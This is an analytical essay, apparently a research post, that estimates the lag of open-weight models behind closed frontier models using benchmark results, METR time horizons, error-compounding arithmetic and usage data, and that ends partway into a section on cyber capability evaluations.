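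The difference is large, and on both sets of tests the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But the two sets also differ in content. The private tests include research-level mathematics, novel machine-learning problems, abstract puzzles and METR's long software tasks, while the public ones include school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge exams and short coding problems. All three benchmarks in Ihle's reasoning category are private, so the analysis can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject.

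Ihle lists several more reasons for caution:

- Developers reported many of the older scores themselves, especially those from 2023 and 2024.
- Some private tests have leaked a little. OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and the ARC puzzles have passed through closed developers' services. Both would raise closed models' scores and make the lag look too long.
- Testers run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model has more chances to cross a threshold by luck.
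- Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decision on which data points to keep, and people overruled it in some cases.

Ihle suspects the gap in real work is larger still, because developers of all kinds train on whatever is easy to score, and private tests tend to be easy to score too. Epoch AI found a little evidence for this when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the open-weight models struggled.

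*GIM* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it splits a single benchmark into public and private halves, so the kind of question stays the same. It tested 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two halves, with no model doing suspiciously well on the public one. Keeping questions secret made almost no difference here. However, the public half may not have been public long enough for anyone to train on it, so the result is more useful as a guide to designing a comparison than as evidence about older tests.

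### Contamination or a different kind of task?

The best-known evidence for contamination in coding is a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6. V4 Pro is 5 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a private one. The 11-point difference may not be entirely due to V4 Pro having seen the public test.

The first of three problems with that is noise. CAISI gives standard errors for V4 Pro of 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.4 on PortBench. It gives none for Opus 4.6, but if its errors are similar to those for Opus 4.8, the 11-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in seven.

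The two benchmarks also have different practical maximum scores. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-Bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found 59.4% so flawed that a correct solution could fail. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solves the problems legitimately should struggle to score much above 84%, which limits the lead a strong model can show. Opus 4.6's odds of success are 1.3 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.9 times on PortBench. The two gaps still differ, but by less than 5 against 16 suggests.

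The third problem is that PortBench separates models that nobody suspects of being followers. The scores below come from CAISI's two reports.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and loses to it by 17 on PortBench. The gap between these two American frontier models therefore shifts by 23 points from one benchmark to the other, twice the shift between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. The closed GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores as V4 Pro on both benchmarks. It is an imperfect control, because it lost 11 points when Chen and colleagues disguised the code, but it shows that an American model can have this profile.

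The tasks are also very different. Most SWE-Bench Verified problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the reference solutions in SWE-Bench Verified change 13 lines of code on average, compared with 361 in the later, harder SWE-Bench Pro and 730 in DeepSWE. CAISI hasn't published the size of PortBench's tasks, but rewriting a whole program in another language presumably takes longer than fixing a bug.

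Weaker models can fall further behind when a task leaves more for them to work out. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, first with the analysis procedure and then without it. Without it, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.09 for the 11 closed models and 0.38 for the 8 open-weight models. The data and questions were the same both times, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. The open-weight models were small enough for the researchers to run locally, so a flagship such as V4 Pro would probably lose less.

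Most of the extra gap on PortBench therefore looks like a domain effect, though contamination may explain a smaller part. Either way, a forecaster interested in long software projects should use the larger gap. The cause does matter for short bug fixes. If contamination causes the extra gap, V4 Pro is worse at short fixes than its 74% implies, and it would score lower on a private set of them. If the kind of task causes it, the 74% is accurate, and V4 Pro would also fall behind on a public set of long tasks.

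### Errors that make followers look worse

Several testing mistakes make the lag look too long. One especially affects open-weight models, because many companies host copies and some do it badly. A host may compress the parameters to save memory or get the settings wrong. *DiFR* (2025) compared copies of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model served by different companies and found that some diverged noticeably from a reference copy. Testers with private questions often use such hosts because they promise not to store the data, so the error mostly affects private tests. Ihle gives it as a reason that the 8-to-10-month figure may be too high.

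It is less clear how much the choice of host affects scores. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found differences between hosts of DeepSeek's models but little detectable link between those differences and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The differences may matter more on long agentic tasks, where small errors can build up over many steps. The developer's own service isn't always a safe reference either. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suspects that errors on Alibaba's own servers caused some of the strange behaviour users reported in its Qwen 3.5. Evaluators can check their setup by reproducing a score the developer has published before running anything new, as CAISI did with its own copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

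A tester can also fail to get a model's best performance. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by only about a point on those tests, so leaving out the prompt could have made the mathematics gap look much larger than it is.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own tools, such as Claude Code, and the open-weight models in a generic scaffold. It then tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and the weaker Inkling's by 7.5. It made little difference to the strongest followers, though their scores were above 95%, which left little room for them to vary.

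Token limits are harder to dismiss. CAISI allowed each model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench, and says these budgets probably help explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other testers'. In the study that disguised the projects, DeepSeek V4 Flash read about a million tokens per task, 6 to 16 times as many as the two GPT models. CAISI's weighting may count repeated input at a discount, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but any cap disadvantages a model that explores at length more than one that goes straight to the answer. This could explain part of V4 Pro's deficit on PortBench. Rerunning the test with larger budgets until the scores stop rising would settle the question. Few testers publish enough to show whether their limits held a model back. When Angulo and colleagues had outside coders examine 41 evaluation documents,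 only 13% reported how much effort the testers had spent on getting the best performance from a model.

Scoring rules can wrongly favour either the follower or the frontier. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a security benchmark in which models write rules for detecting attacks. Under the original scoring, the typical open-weight model beat the typical closed one on two of the measures, 0.63 to 0.43 and 0.92 to 0.80. Under the new scoring, the typical closed model led on both, 0.70 to 0.63 and 0.96 to 0.84. The best open and closed models were never more than 0.04 apart on any measure, so the rescoring would change a lag estimate based on typical models far more than one based on the best models.

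## Measuring the lag in reasoning, mathematics and science

Reasoning was the first domain in which followers showed how quickly they could catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The full o1 followed in December. DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, counting from the September models. Counting from the full o1, the lag was little more than a month.

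The method was reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, and it spread fast because a program only has to compare each attempt's final answer with the known one. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so followers didn't need to see the reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden. They could also train on decades of published school competition problems with answers. DeepSeek described its method in a paper, and other developers could train smaller models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

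*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that R1 still trailed the closed reasoning models on WeirdML, a test made of unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after o1-preview was released, no open model had matched o1 on that test.

### Competition mathematics and short science questions

R1 also scored well below today's followers on ordinary competition problems. CAISI tested R1 again in its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the two 2026 reports continue the series. SMT and OTIS-AIME are sets of high-school mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

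| Model | Released | OTIS-AIME | SMT | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 58% | 75% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 73% | 88% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 100% | 99% | 96% |

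Kimi K2 Thinking passed GPT-5 on SMT three months after GPT-5 came out but was still 8 points behind on OTIS-AIME. V4 Pro passed GPT-5 on all three tests after about eight months.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is much less informative, because both sides score close to the maximum. CAISI uses 143 competition problems (30 from OTIS-AIME, 58 from SMT and 55 from PUMaC). The scores in CAISI's July report imply that GPT-5.5 missed about three of them, GLM-5.2 about four, and V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 about five each.

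CAISI rates V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5 overall, which means V4 Pro's odds of solving a task are about 14 times lower. A model with that lead over V4 Pro would miss fewer than one of the 143 problems, so even the full overall gap would produce a difference of only about five problems here. The observed difference is two or three, and CAISI's error bars allow for roughly three either way, so the result is consistent with both equal ability and a gap as large as the overall one.

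FrontierScience gives better evidence because its top scores are well below 100%. CAISI used its short-answer questions, which are at the level of international science olympiads. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and V4 Pro 73.5%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5, 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview, each with a standard error of about 3 points. CAISI also found V4 Pro slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. If the questions were all about equally hard, a model 460 points behind GPT-5.5 would have scored around 20%. V4 Pro's near parity in short-answer science therefore looks real, though the questions being public may have helped it. Neither science test requires a model to design or run an experiment.

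### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which a model has to work out an unstated rule. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. CAISI measured V4 Pro at 46%, Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have the same format and differ only in difficulty, so comparing them shows what a saturated test hides. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, both records for an open-weight model at the end of July. Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, scored 98.5% and 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Fable 5 leads by 4 points on the easier test, which alone would suggest that Moonshot had almost caught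 up, and by 29 points on the harder one. Measured in odds of success, however, its advantage is similar on both, with odds 3.8 times Kimi K3's on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.4 times on ARC-AGI-2.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are now nearing the maximum in the same way. An October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%, when the leader, GPT-6 Astra, was at 95.0%. DeepSeek's gap to the leader had halved since spring, from 33 points to 17, but the leader's odds of a correct answer had grown from 4.4 to 5.3 times DeepSeek's.

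The lag on ARC-AGI-2, measured in months, has been fairly steady. Kimi K3's 60.4% in July came about five months after Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's 78.1% in October came about six months after GPT-5.5. Both estimates are rough because CAISI averages the puzzle scores differently from ARC Prize, and because another closed model may have reached either level earlier, which would make the lag longer.

Small teams have outscored the general-purpose open models on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by building systems specifically for them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on a private set of the puzzles in this year's competition. The best scored 91.25%, up from last year's winning score of 24.03%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. These results suggest that the followers lag here partly because of what they have chosen to train for.

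ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 7.78% on 9 July, so the backward-looking lag is about 100 days. But closed models improved during those 100 days. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September in the standard test setup, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The 100-day lag is therefore a poor forecast of how long DeepSeek will need to get from 6% to 63%.

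Scores on this test depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%, far above its standard result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one reason for such differences is that the official setup at the time discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test with the reasoning kept and reported a much higher score. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach to keep comparisons fair. A follower might also gain from a setup tuned to its model, so the standard figure is the better one to compare with DeepSeek's.

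### Harder mathematics

FrontierMath, the mathematical counterpart of ARC-AGI-2, is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems with known answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, the June 2026 version has 338 problems, of which only 12 are public. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, though that model was then seven months old and Kimi K3's overall lag was only four or five months. GPT-5.2 Pro also trailed newer closed models, so the lag on FrontierMath was more than seven months.

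Moonshot's list of 35 results for Kimi K3 included no comparable test. The closest were MathVision, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions. scaling01 classifies the last two as mostly tests of knowledge, and a good score on them would not show that Kimi K3 can work through a long proof.

Unsolved problems are harder still, and there is little basis for comparing models on them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen by Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them. A model has 72 hours and $300 of computing per problem, and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

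Epoch AI did not test any open-weight models. A score of zero would have been uninformative because Claude Fable 5.1 also scored zero, and a test that is too hard hides a lag just as one that is too easy does. The result also depends on spending. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 when given larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

At least one open-weight model has helped to settle an open question. For a finite set of whole numbers *A*, mathematicians compare the number of different sums of two members, |*A* + *A*|, with the number of different differences, |*A* − *A*|. Dividing each by the size of the set gives two growth factors, σ for sums and δ for differences. Mathematicians already knew that

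σ<sup>1/2</sup> ≤ δ ≤ σ<sup>2</sup>

and that the exponent 2 on the right is the best possible. They didn't know whether the 1/2 on the left could be improved. Lin and Li (2026) proved that it can't, by constructing a family of sets for which log σ / log δ gets as close to 2 as one likes. They developed the construction and proof with Hyra, a research agent that runs on Tencent's open-weight model Hy3. *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* provides a version that Lean has checked.

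Lin and Li posted their result on 29 July 2026. Ten weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine calls that result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. These dates don't establish a ten-week lag, because nobody has shown that the two problems are equally hard, and OpenAI's model was not available to the public.

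Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give more general reasons why announced proofs can't be used to rank models. Developers announce successes and not failures, and they often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Different developers also try different problems. Human help is especially hard to separate from the AI's contribution. On its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, Epoch AI at first credited AI with a solution only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's own, but so many mixed cases came up that it added a "human + AI" label in September. Lin and Li describe Hyra's role as assistance, so their result probably belongs in that category.

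No follower has publicly matched the frontier on unsolved mathematics, then, but nobody has run the same problems on both kinds of model either.

### Visual and spatial reasoning

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a test that asks AI systems at which step of the instructions each labelled part of a piece of IKEA furniture first appears. The published version uses 60 photos from three furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind on this test, compared with an average of four months across all subjects.

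At that speed, scores rise about 36 points in seven months, so the best open model may well answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. The estimate is imprecise because the test has only 60 photos. If each photo counts as one question, chance alone can move a score by six or seven points, which is more than a month of progress. The direction of the result agrees with Epoch AI's earlier impression that AI models are weaker at visual and spatial reasoning than at reasoning about text.

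### What followers copy quickly

| Kind of reasoning | Follower's position | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | passed GPT-5 in three to eight months; now too close to the maximum to measure | 3 tests, 143 problems |
| Short-answer science | 4 to 6 points behind GPT-5.5 | 2 tests, 2 follower models |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | about five to six months behind, possibly more | 1 test, 2 follower models |
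| Interactive puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | about 100 days looking back; 57 points behind in October | 1 test, 1 follower model |
| Research-level mathematics with known answers | more than seven months behind | 1 test, 1 follower model |
| Unsolved mathematics | unknown | 1 published result |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | about seven months behind | 1 test, 60 photos |

Only the first two rows are based on more than one test, and followers also do best in those rows. A forecaster can be fairly confident that followers will soon match frontier models on short problems with a known answer at the level of a school competition or a science degree. The longer lags in the other rows are plausible, but one new model could change any of them.

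Whether a program can check the answer doesn't explain the difference between the rows. Programs also check ARC-AGI-2 grids and FrontierMath answers, yet followers were about five to six months behind on the grids and more than seven months behind on FrontierMath. Practice material probably also matters, because a developer can collect thousands of competition problems with answers but very few research-level ones. The followers' lag in mathematics may also never have been shorter, and the competition tests may just have become too easy to show it. The FrontierMath result supports that reading, though it comes from a single model.

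## Measuring the lag in coding and long agentic tasks

Followers have gained most in coding. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index shrank from about 15 months to one or two. The lag grew moderately on most of the other 17 measures, which kept the average flat. The calculation appeared on a company blog, but the scores came from Artificial Analysis.

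Lambert argued in February 2026 that coding was the one domain where open models would stay close behind, and expected them to trail by six to nine months overall. Coding suits followers because GitHub hosts an enormous amount of public code and a program can score the results. A developer can take a public project, undo an old bug fix and ask the model to repair the bug. The project's tests then check the repair, so the developer can repeat this across thousands of projects without paying anyone to read the answers.

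### Who produced the coding scores

Some of the most flattering coding results come from the followers' own developers.

| Result | Who produced the scores |
|---|---|
| Open models one or two months behind on the coding index | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding | Z.ai, its developer |
| GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests | Z.ai |
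| Kimi K3 comparable to US frontier models on 8 coding tests | Moonshot, its developer |
| GLM-5.2 at 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4.8 at 87% | CAISI |

*GLM-5.3* (2026), a post on Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts Z.ai's scores as genuine and puts the model more or less at the frontier on agentic coding benchmarks. It also suggests that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals, and that Z.ai cares somewhat more about public benchmarks because they move its share price. scaling01 is similarly positive about Kimi K3's coding. Two of Moonshot's eight coding tests, ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, involve larger tasks than the usual bug fix. Kimi K3 is also level with Fable 5, which was then 37 days old, on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for AI chips.

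CAISI's results indicate a longer lag. In its December 2025 report, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% of SWE-Bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4, which is more than five months older, solved 67%. GLM-5.2 reached 75% in June 2026, a little over four months after Opus 4.6, which CAISI scored at 79%. These lags of five and four months are minimums, because an earlier closed model may have reached the follower's score first. The second is less certain, because the 4-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is not much larger than the error on a single score. Still, "one or two months" is probably the optimistic end of the range even for short coding tasks.

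### Benchmarks for longer work

Agent benchmarks test more than bug fixing. Cloutier and colleagues combined four of them: Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE for software, BrowseComp-Plus for web research, and τ³-banking for knowledge work. They ran most of the tests themselves and scored each model relative to the best result. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Kimi K3 then scored above Fable 5.

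They conclude that the time followers need to catch up halves with each new era of AI models, but their numbers fit this only loosely. On their tests, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the agent era, the lag is 4.8 months measured from Opus 4.5, but six months measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same four tests.

The composite shows followers as close to the frontier on long tasks as on short ones, but it may overstate how close they are. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train on close imitations of public benchmarks, and still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work. Two followers' DeepSWE scores also fell when testers made small changes to the tasks.

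Other results favour the frontier more clearly:

- Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, but fell well behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Tool-Decathlon, according to The Decoder.
- Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, summarises Mozilla's finding that open models match closed ones on coding, while closed models still lead on reasoning and complex agentic work. Mozilla campaigns for open models, which makes the concession more believable.
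- On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 came within four points of the leader, Claude Opus 5, by NeuronFeed's account. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts its successor 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in December.

New closed models account for part of that last change. Artificial Analysis also seems to have made the index harder, since Kimi K3 scored 57 in the summer and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October.

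### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, measures task length directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled engineers to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

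*p*(*t*) = σ(*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

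In mid-2025, METR ran six DeepSeek and Qwen models eight times each on 131 tasks and concluded that DeepSeek's latest models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. METR also published each model's horizon and release date, so the standard procedure gives a lag in days. A commenter on Ihle's *how far behind are open models* gives METR's later figures for Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Follower | Released | 50% horizon | First frontier model to match it | Lag at 50% | Lag at 80% |
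|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | GPT-4 | 555 days | 555 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | o1-preview | 105 days | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 90 days | 130 days |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 153 days | 109 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min | o1 | 174 days | 258 days |
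| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | o3 | 204 days | 255 days |

The lag fell to three months with R1, then more than doubled as followers moved from half-hour tasks to hour-long ones. It also tends to be longer at 80% reliability. R1-0528 could do longer tasks than R1 at 50% reliability, but its 80% horizon was shorter, at 3.8 minutes against 4.3. A slightly higher 80% horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking would cut its lag to 204 days, because its horizon, which the commenter rounds to 15 minutes, is almost identical to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

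Horizons also give a lag through their rate of growth. If the frontier's horizon doubles every *D* months, a follower whose horizon is *h*<sub>F</sub> is at the level the leader's developer had passed

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>L</sub> / *h*<sub>F</sub>)

months before it reached *h*<sub>L</sub>. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, which is 1.24 doublings above Kimi K2 Thinking's 58. With scaling01's doubling time of four months, that is about five months. GPT-5 was already three months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, so the total is eight months, close to the two figures in the table.

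Each row's estimate is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which would put the lag anywhere from six weeks to eleven months if the frontier models' horizons were exact. The real range is probably narrower, because the models were tested on many of the same tasks and their estimates share some error. METR also spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, which could make the followers look weaker than they are.

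Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans matters less for the lag. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't change the dates when the frontier passed each follower's horizon.

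In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The Chinese models' time horizon rose from 2 minutes for Qwen2-72B in June 2024 to 31 minutes for R1-0528 a year later, almost exactly the range where difficulty barely changes. A forecast that extended that trend would have overestimated their later progress.

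### Does the lag grow with task length?

The METR table alone can't show whether the lag grows with task length. The followers that attempted longer tasks also came later, so a change in the frontier's speed would look the same as an effect of task length. Comparing one follower with the frontier on short and long tasks at the same date avoids this problem, but the result depends on which frontier model is used. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the shorter tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and 4.9 times on PortBench's longer program rewrites. Claude Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks.

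METR's log runs to May 2026 but lists no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking. Mozilla's 4.4-month estimate of the lag comes from a trend fitted to METR's data, so it may rest on few recent followers.

METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its measurements above 16 hours are still unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November update. If a follower and a leader are both beyond 16 hours, METR's suite could show them as tied when there is a real gap.

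Most of this evidence fits a lag of six to eight months on tasks of an hour or more, and one to four or five months on short coding tasks. The SemiAnalysis composite is the main result against this. I consider the longer figure tentative because Kimi K2 Thinking is the only follower METR measured near one hour.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks magnify differences between models that are hard to see on short ones. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *r*, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

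| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 97% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

A two-point gap in success rate per step becomes a 39-point gap over 50 steps. The better model's odds of success are 3 times the other's on one step, 5.5 times on 50 steps and nearly 12 times on 100. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/(1 − *r*) steps, which is 69 steps for the better model and 23 for the other, so a model with a third of the error rate has three times the horizon. By this reasoning, Kimi K2 Thinking made about 2.4 times as many fatal mistakes as GPT-5 for the same amount of work.

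Compounding errors make the score gap grow with task length, but they don't make the lag in months grow. Suppose the leader reached 97% reliability per step in January and the follower reached it in July. The follower is then six months behind on both 5-step and 500-step tasks, because the same reliability per step produces the same score at any given length. The lag grows with task length only if long tasks also require another skill that followers acquire more slowly, such as noticing and undoing early mistakes. That is plausible, since long tasks cost more to train on, but it doesn't follow from compounding alone.

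Real failures are also less random than the illustration assumes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were independent slips, nearly all of the tasks would have mixed results. Many failures must therefore come from something a particular task requires that the model can't do.

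That weakens a common argument that a cheap follower can make up the difference by trying again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The LessWrong post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* applies this to pairs of Chinese and American models and finds that two attempts by the Chinese model usually match one by its rival. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Opus 4.5 at the 50% horizon. Two attempts reach 50% when *p* is at least 29%, so the other Chinese models must have been above that. But a second attempt doesn't help on a task the model always fails, and the user still needs a way to tell which attempt worked. Automatic tests can show this for much coding work, but far less often for research reports.

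### Good enough for most work

Many users don't notice the lag, or don't mind it. In weeks of conversations after GLM-5.2's release, Interconnects regularly heard from AI researchers who kept using it because it was fast and because nobody else could change the model they were using. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its computing capacity. NeuronFeed, citing Mozilla, says that open-weight models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Their share was about a third in late 2025.

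Price explains much of this. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's comparison, in which the best open model was two points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of the price. The cheaper model is the sensible choice for a task that both can do, and every new open model increases the number of such tasks. One commenter on Ihle's post has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a small Qwen model because its limits force them to supervise it more closely and understand the resulting code better.

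This is good evidence that followers are useful, but it doesn't reliably measure how far behind they are. Most of the traffic may be work that frontier models could do a year ago. OpenRouter's data also excludes companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, rather than finished jobs. A follower that explores at length, as DeepSeek V4 Flash does, uses more tokens per job.

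Spending, by contrast, suggests that followers still lag. In its July report, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of use as open ones. Some of that difference comes from brand, convenience and the fact that anyone can host an open model cheaply, but customers are also paying for work that followers can't yet do reliably. Lambert still pays for the best closed models for that reason.

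## Measuring the lag in cyberattack capability

In computer security, as in coding, followers are closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones. Government institutes have run many of the tests, so the evidence depends less on tests by the followers' own developers. Even so, published estimates of the lag for models released in 2026 range from four months to more than seven.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a program that uses it. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine.

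### Short tasks and a simulated network

The longest-running comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or analysing an unfamiliar program. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with no security training, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner, and 8 need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

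GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though the evidence is weak at the expert level, which had only eight tasks. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Each follower still matched the same closed models when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens, so the token limit doesn't explain these lags.

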